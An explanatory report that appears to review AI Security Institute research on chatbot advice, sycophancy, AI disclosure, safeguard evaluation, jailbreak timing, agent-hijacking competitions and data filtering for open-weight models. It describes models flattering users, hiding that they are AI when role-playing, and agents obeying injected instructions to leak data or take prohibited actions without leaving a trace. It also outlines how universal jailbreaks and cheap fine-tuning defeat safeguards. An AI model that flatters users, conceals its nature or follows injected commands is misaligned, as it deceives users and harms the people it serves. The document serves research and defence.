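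The team tested eight versions of the chatbot in a 2×2×2 design. They instructed it to recommend either specific actions or general advice, with either strong or little emphasis on safety, and either gave it the participant's personal details or withheld them. A ninth group, the control, chatted with GPT-4o about hobbies and interests. Comparing the other groups with this one separates the value of discussing a personal problem from that of having any pleasant conversation.

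Across the eight advice groups, 75.6% of participants said they had followed the advice, compared with 59.5% of the hobby group. The 16-point difference is more informative than the 75.6%, because nobody checked what participants had done. Some may have said yes because they thought the researchers hoped for it, and the high rate in the hobby group suggests that participants were inclined to say yes. The trial also had no human advisers, so it cannot show whether people follow a chatbot's advice more readily than a friend's or a doctor's.

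The 75.6% figure also does not fit the paper's breakdown by topic. Luettgau and colleagues report that 73.0% of people who discussed health followed the advice, compared with 70.5% of those who discussed relationships and 64.8% of those who discussed careers. All three are below the overall figure, so the team seems to have calculated them from a different set of participants.

People did not seem much more cautious when more was at stake. Among those who rated their problem as very severe, 62% reported following the advice. The rate was also above 60% for advice that automated graders rated as high-stakes, although most people had asked about fairly minor matters.

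The advice was mostly safe. A filter checked every reply and replaced any that looked harmful before the participant saw it. After reviewing the flagged replies, the team judged 0.09% of all replies potentially harmful. Without the filter, 22 participants would have seen at least one. Telling GPT-4o to be safe made no detectable difference, but harmful replies were so rare that the study might have missed a real effect. The results do not establish that GPT-4o is safe without such a filter, or with people in crisis.

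Immediately after the conversation, the advice groups had lower well-being than the hobby group. By the follow-up, the difference had disappeared (−0.02 on the well-being scale, interval −0.07 to 0.04). People who followed the advice reported greater improvements than those who did not, but this was just as true of people who followed advice about hobbies. People who were already motivated to make changes may have been more likely both to follow the advice and to feel better.

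Personal advice was no better for well-being than a chat about hobbies. Like the companionship trial, this one had no group without a chatbot, so it cannot show whether either kind of conversation was better than none. Well-being is also a demanding test of a single conversation, because good advice about a job application could be useful without changing someone's score on a depression questionnaire three weeks later.

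### Personalisation

Giving GPT-4o access to personal details raised the share of people who followed its advice from 73.6% to 77.7%. The interval for the difference is about 0.2 to 8 points, so the effect could be negligible. Personalisation also slightly improved well-being at follow-up compared with the other advice groups, but not with the hobby group. In the companionship trial, memory of past conversations made people see the model as slightly more of a friend but had little effect on most other outcomes.

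These results fit the small effect of personalisation on political persuasion, and a trial by Google DeepMind, which builds chatbots, had a similar result. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people discussed relationships with a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One group's chatbot had a memory of earlier sessions, another's had a profile drawn from a long questionnaire, and a third's had no information about the user. People felt closer to the chatbot with each session, at about the same rate in all three groups.

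The DeepMind trial's findings on advice partly differ from AISI's. After the first session, people with a personalised chatbot were less inclined to take its advice than people without one, even in the memory group, whose chatbot had nothing to remember yet. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that the extra instructions telling the model how to personalise may have been the cause. If so, the wording of the prompt may explain part of the apparent effect of personal information in such trials.

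After five days, people in the memory group and the group without personalisation were less comfortable asking other people for advice, while the questionnaire group's comfort asking friends and experts did not change. Every group used a chatbot, so the trial cannot show that the chatbot caused the decline.

Personalisation may have a larger effect than these trials found, because their models had at most a questionnaire or a few weeks of short chats to draw on. A commercial assistant may have years of conversations and access to someone's email. Luettgau and colleagues suggest that their 4-point effect may be a lower bound, which is reasonable but untested.

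### Tests of the models alone

Trials like these take months, and companies have often replaced the model by the time the results appear. Tests that examine only a model's replies are much quicker. Gausen argues that such tests can detect manipulative behaviour but cannot measure its effect, which also depends on the user, the length of the interaction and the setting.

In *Ask Don't Tell*, Dubois, Ududec and colleagues (2026) used this kind of test to find out what makes models sycophantic. They took 40 debatable yes-or-no questions, such as whether couples who share a mother tongue have stronger bonds, and rewrote each as ten statements of varying confidence. GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 responded to all of them, and two of these models graded the responses from 0 to 15 for flattery, excessive agreement and similar faults.

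The model showed almost no sycophancy when users asked questions. When they made statements instead, sycophancy was 24 percentage points higher, and it increased with how certain the user sounded. The test design may explain part of this gap, because a neutral question gives the model no opinion to agree with. Having the model turn a statement into a question before answering reduced sycophancy more than telling it not to be sycophantic.

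GPT-4o, the model used in the advice trial, was the most sycophantic of the three models. An exploratory analysis of the trial linked flattery to people following advice more often, though overall sycophancy had no clear link. A newer, less flattering model might therefore influence people less, but Dubois and colleagues tested no human users, so their study cannot settle this.

RealityTest, AISI's test of whether models disclose that they are AI, has a similar limit. It covered text models and six speech models, and the speech models disclosed that they were AI in response to 10% to 57% of direct questions. The wording of the question explained 26% of the variation in disclosure for text models and 37% for speech models, while the choice of model explained 18% and 10%. Giving the best-performing models a role to play, with no instruction to hide anything, lowered their disclosure rates from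 75–91% to 52–78%.

Companion apps make it harder to decide when a model should disclose that it is an AI, because the user has often asked for a fictional character. In *Disclosure By Design*, Gausen, Wallbridge and colleagues (2026) propose that the model may answer a question about its character's childhood in role, but must drop the role when a user sincerely asks whether it is an AI. This is a sensible rule against deception, but it would probably do little to reduce attachment. Participants in the companionship trial knew they were talking to an AI, and many were still sad when the conversations ended.

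*Should AI systems behave like people?* reports the AI Security Institute's first survey on relationships with AI, conducted with 1,583 UK adults in March 2024. In that survey, 65% opposed people forming such relationships even if they eased loneliness, and 17% disagreed. The survey covered only text chatbots because few people had used a voice model. These views may change, given how far a month of using a warm model moved people towards seeing it as a friend.

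## Testing safeguards and AI agents by attacking them

A successful attack shows that a safeguard has a weakness, but a failed attack shows much less, because a better attacker, or the same one with more time, might have succeeded. Results from the institute's Safeguard Analysis team can therefore help decide whether to release a model only if someone has first specified how much resistance to attack is enough.

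### Principles for judging a safeguard

In February 2025, the AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* set out five steps for developers:

1. State the requirement. A rule that users may not carry out cyber-attacks with the model becomes a requirement that the safeguards must prevent them from doing so. The developer also names the attackers it has in mind and its assumptions.
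2. Describe the safeguards. Some block harmful output, some keep dangerous people off the system, and some keep the other protections working over time.
3. Collect evidence from red-teaming, fixed sets of harmful requests and automated attacks. Outsiders should produce or check some of it.
4. Plan regular reassessment, because people will find new jailbreaks after release.
5. Decide whether the evidence and the plan meet the requirement, and preferably let outsiders criticise the reasoning.

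The five steps contain no numbers, so a developer could follow them all after setting itself an easy requirement. They also don't include a method for estimating danger from red-teaming results.

### From hours of effort to an estimate of risk

Three months later, staff at the institute and outside collaborators proposed a way to do that in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025). A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence for each claim, that a system is safe enough in a particular setting. The paper works through one that an imaginary developer might make. The main claim is that an AI assistant with safeguards adds no more than a set amount of expected harm, such as deaths or financial damage per year.

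The argument concerns novices, meaning people with little relevant experience and less than $30,000. Its starting assumption is that the model could help them if it had no safeguards. Experts write a set of harmful requests that represents one route to large-scale harm, and a paid red team tries to get the protected model to fulfil them. The developer records how long each tester spends evading the safeguards and how many requests the model fulfils.

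Banning testers' accounts would waste much of the test, so the developer lets them continue and adds a time penalty for each ban they would have received. A separate team measures how long it takes to regain access after a ban, which sets the size of the penalty.

The developer then puts the times into an "uplift model". For any situation, the expected yearly harm is

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

where a is the number of attempts per year, D is the damage from a successful one, f(t) describes how long novices are willing to spend, and p(t) is the chance that an attempt of length t succeeds. The risk from the assistant is R with the protected assistant available minus R with no assistant at all. (The paper's formula for the case with no assistant contains the success curve for the unprotected assistant, apparently by mistake.)

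Safeguards reduce risk by delaying success. Suppose a novice needs answers to 30 requests, which would take 15 days with an unprotected model, and evading the safeguards takes another 45 days. The novice now needs 60 days to reach the chance of success they would have had after 15, and anyone who gives up sooner has a lower chance than they would have had without safeguards. A safeguard that can be broken can therefore still reduce risk a great deal, provided evading it takes more time than most attackers will spend.

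The hypothetical developer keeps testing after release. Once it forecasts too much risk, it has a month to fix the safeguards or restrict access. In one simulation, a jailbreak that defeated every safeguard took three months to push the risk over the limit, so a one-month response was fast enough. That margin depends on the simulation's example values. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that the approach does not work well for harms that need only a few requests or a few days.

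They also call the uplift model a toy with highly uncertain parameters. Much of the evidence in the safety case is expert judgement, including estimates of how many people will try and how long they will persist, which are among the hardest things to know. The method is still useful because a critic can change a number they dispute and see how much the answer changes. But it has not become a standard. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, finds "no agreed way to judge whether those safeguards are effective".

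### How long experts need

The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) says its testers had found a universal jailbreak, one that works across many harmful requests, in every system they had tested. The institute's published figures measure how long experts need to find one, and that time varied greatly.

| Comparison | Weaker protection | Stronger protection |
|---|---|---|
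| Two models released six months apart, biological misuse | 10 minutes | Over 7 hours |
| Same model, other misuse and biological misuse | 10 minutes | 5 hours |
| Open-weight model and well-defended closed model | 20 minutes | 5 hours |
| Two companies' recent models, biological misuse | 30 minutes | At least ten times as long |

The increase from 10 minutes to over seven hours, about fortyfold, is the report's best-known result on safeguards. It comes from two models, which the institute does not name, in the area of misuse that companies defend most heavily. The 10-minute attack was already public, while the seven-hour attack was new, so part of the increase reflects the difference between looking up an attack and inventing one. Once found, the attacks got the older model to comply with 98% of the harmful requests and the newer one with 89%. The other rows of the table suggest that the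 strength of safeguards depends heavily on the company and the subject.

Seven hours is also short by the standards of the safety case. Clymer and colleagues count a misuse attempt only if a novice spends more than two weeks on it, and an extra working day would barely delay that. The safeguard would matter much more if novices needed weeks to do what the expert did in a day. The institute expects them to need "far longer", but the report gives no figure, and the human jailbreaking studies planned in the 2025 agenda are the obvious way to get one. However long novices would need on their own, they need hardly any time if they can copy an expert's jailbreak from the internet.

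As of late October 2026, the institute's blog listed no second Trends Report to extend the comparison. In February 2026, the institute reported an automated attack that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems, so hours of human effort are a less complete measure of how hard a safeguard is to break.

### The 2025 competition to hijack agents

AgentHarm, the institute's 2024 benchmark, covers harmful tasks that an agent's own user requests, but not indirect prompt injection. A public competition in spring 2025 covered both.

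The company Gray Swan ran the competition from 8 March to 6 April, with sponsorship from AISI, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and others. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), a paper by researchers from Gray Swan, AISI and elsewhere, reports the results. Almost 2,000 people competed for $171,800 in prizes by attacking agents built on 22 models in 44 simulated workplaces and services. The agents had simulated tools and explicit rules, but no real patients' records or real money. AI judges assessed the attacks, and human experts from AISI and its US counterpart settled appeals.

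Participants made about 1.8 million attempts, and over 62,000 succeeded. Every model repeatedly broke its rules in every type of behaviour tested. The table gives the attack success rate, which the organisers calculated as the percentage of user sessions in which an attack achieved its aim.

| What the attacker wanted | Direct | Indirect | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leak confidential information | 7.8% | 29.8% | 17.1% |
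| Adopt a goal that conflicts with its rules | 7.0% | Not tested | 7.0% |
| Produce prohibited content | 4.8% | 15.9% | 8.9% |
| Take a prohibited action | 4.2% | 36.8% | 15.9% |
| Every category combined | 5.7% | 27.1% | 12.7% |

Indirect attacks succeeded more often than direct ones in every category where participants could use them, and almost nine times as often at producing prohibited actions. The direct and indirect scenarios also differed in ways other than the route of attack, so the exact ratio means little, but the choice of scenarios is unlikely to explain a gap this large and consistent. The result is a concern for anyone who wants an agent to read their email, since emails can carry indirect attacks.

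Dividing the 62,000 successes by the 1.8 million attempts gives about 3.4%, much less than the 12.7% in the table. Both percentages are correct, but the table's is a share of sessions rather than attempts. It is higher because an attacker may make several attempts in one session, so there are fewer sessions than attempts. If 12.7% were a simple pooled rate, it would imply about 490,000 sessions, with between three and four attempts in each on average.

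More capable models were not reliably harder to hijack. When the institute tested models with attacks from the competition, their scores on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097). GPT-4.5 was far larger than GPT-4o but not correspondingly more robust. The institute concludes in its Trends Report that resistance depends mostly on how much effort a company puts into its defences, so buyers of agents can't assume that the next model will be more resistant.

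### The follow-up and the problem of comparing rates

Gray Swan ran a second competition with AISI, its US counterpart and several AI companies. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, March 2026) reports the results. The scenarios covered agents that use business tools, write code or operate a computer screen. To succeed in most scenarios, an attack had to make the agent do something harmful and leave no sign of it in the agent's reply, since a user who sees nothing odd will not step in.

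| | Spring 2025 | Published March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Almost 2,000 | 464 |
| Models | 22 | 13 |
| Scenarios | 44 | 41 |
| Attacks allowed | Direct and indirect | Indirect only |
| Concealment | Not required | Required in most scenarios |
| Attempts | About 1.8 million | 271,588 |
| Successes | Over 62,000 | 8,648 |
| Main published rate | 12.7% of sessions | 0.5% to 8.5% of attempts, by model |

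Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest rate and Gemini 2.5 Pro the highest. The share of attempts that succeeded barely changed between the two competitions, from 3.4% to 3.2%, although the bottom row would look like a large improvement in security on a graph. Participants in the second competition could also try an attack several times before submitting it for judging, and 12.8% of their 67,634 submissions succeeded, coincidentally close to the 2025 session rate.

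These comparisons don't show a trend, because almost everything else changed too. Allowing only indirect attacks should have raised the success rate, judging by the 2025 results, while requiring concealment should have lowered it. Dziemian and colleagues switched off extended reasoning in most of the models. They also showed attackers the agent's earlier conversation and the exact action to aim for, so they describe their rates as an upper bound on what attackers could achieve in a single turn.

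To measure progress, organisers would have to test old and new models on the same tasks, under the same rules and with equally skilled attackers. Replaying old attacks would not be enough, because developers may have fixed those weaknesses and attackers will have changed their methods. Dziemian and colleagues therefore plan to run new rounds every quarter. The competitions have also become part of testing before release. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on the company's first open-weight model, lists Gray Swan's indirect injection tests and a public bounty challenge among its outside evaluations.

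Even a low success rate per attempt can give an attacker a high chance of eventually breaking in. If each attempt has a 0.5% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the attacker has about a 39% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts (1 − 0.995^100). If the success rate is 8.5% per attempt, the chance is about 59% after ten attempts.

Real attempts are not independent, and assuming they are can make estimates too high or too low. Participants saw how the agent responded and adjusted their next attempt, which makes later attempts more likely to work. They also reused attacks that had worked on other models. OpenAI's o3 joined the 2025 competition late, and the organisers warn that this may have inflated the success rate of attacks against it.

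However, the 0.5% is an average, and some scenarios may be much harder to attack than others. If half the scenarios had a 1% success rate and the other half were impossible, the average would still be 0.5%, but an attacker who picked a scenario at random and made 100 attempts would succeed about 32% of the time instead of 39%. Attackers' skill also varies, and a small number of participants had a disproportionate influence on the results. The 39% is a good reason not to dismiss a 0.5% success rate, but it is not a forecast for any particular company's agent.

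### Fixing and reporting weaknesses

Dziemian and colleagues gave each participating AI company the attacks on its own models, and gave AISI and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the full set. The two government bodies also test safeguards directly for companies under voluntary agreements.

Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes tests of the company's Constitutional Classifiers, the filters around its Claude models. Anthropic patched several of the weaknesses the testers found. After one universal jailbreak, it restructured the whole safeguard system, because patching that single attack would have left similar ones open. OpenAI worked with AISI from May to August 2025 on preventing biological misuse of GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, according to CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site.

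Both companies gave the testers prototypes of new defences, internal documents and versions of their models without safeguards. Anthropic also showed them how its filters scored each attack. An ordinary attacker has none of this, so a weakness that took government testers a day to find might take an outsider much longer. The access is still justified, because the aim is to find weaknesses before someone with more time does.

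The main evidence that this work made the products safer comes from the companies and the government bodies that took part. Neither company's account gives attack success rates from before and after the fixes. Anthropic's redesign is the most convincing example, because a company is unlikely to rebuild its defences over a trivial finding.

In September 2025, AISI and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's cybersecurity agency, proposed principles for programmes that accept, and sometimes pay for, outside reports of ways around a safeguard. They drew on AISI's experience of judging the 2025 agent competition and on the NCSC's existing guidance for software flaws, according to the trade magazine Professional Security. AISI and the NCSC also supported the bounty programmes that OpenAI and Anthropic had recently launched, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports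 Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*.

Gleave writes in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that OpenAI and Anthropic are the only leading developers that give outside researchers a concrete way to report jailbreaks. For jailbreaks related to weapons of mass destruction, a researcher must first be admitted to the programme and sign a confidentiality agreement. The company then grades the report by criteria the researcher cannot see, and must give permission before any of it becomes public. Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for developers, so he has an interest in the rules but also direct experience of them. Some secrecy is reasonable for a working jailbreak on biological weapons, but it also prevents anyone outside the company from knowing how many reports the company ignored.

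### Safeguards for open-weight models

Once a company has released a model's weights, it can no longer patch the model or ban a user. The AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* (August 2025) identifies two especially important measures. Auditors should have full access to a model before release so they can test what it can do after hostile retraining, and developers should remove dangerous material from the training data so the model never learns it.

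*Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study by AISI, the research group EleutherAI and the University of Oxford, tested data filtering on language models with 6.9 billion parameters. According to the University of Oxford (2025), the team removed 8–9% of the training data with little effect on general performance. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of hostile fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens (pieces of text), whereas defences that developers add after training usually fail within a few dozen steps.

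However, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that an attacker with suitable data could undo the filtering in *Deep Ignorance* for less than $100 of computing. Their study, which AISI published in October 2026, tested the same defence on protein language models. These models learn from sequences of amino acids instead of sentences, and biologists use them to predict, for example, how a mutation will affect a protein. They are usually open-weight, and someone could misuse them to help design a dangerous virus.

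The team trained models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, with and without viral proteins in the data. From the smallest size to the largest, models trained without viral proteins improved only 36% as much as the others at predicting mutations in viral proteins, but 99% as much for other proteins. The effect varied by virus family, with most of the shortfall in retroviruses and hardly any change in some others.

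The team then fine-tuned the filtered models on the missing data, which restored almost all of the lost ability. Even for the largest model, this took less than 0.5% as much data as the original training and cost between $47 and $79. The cost rose with model size, so filtering might be a real obstacle for much larger models, but this extrapolates from small ones. These costs also leave out the work of finding the data, though most of it is public for proteins. Maiwald and colleagues trained each model only once and measured skill at prediction tasks, not the ability to cause harm.

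Filtering therefore offers some protection against people who use a model without modifying it, but little against anyone with modest skills, the right data and $80. Maiwald and colleagues suggest controlling access to the models or to the data needed to retrain them. Controlling the models may not be enough if an AI agent can rebuild one from its published description. The institute tested whether agents can do this in a separate study released the same day.
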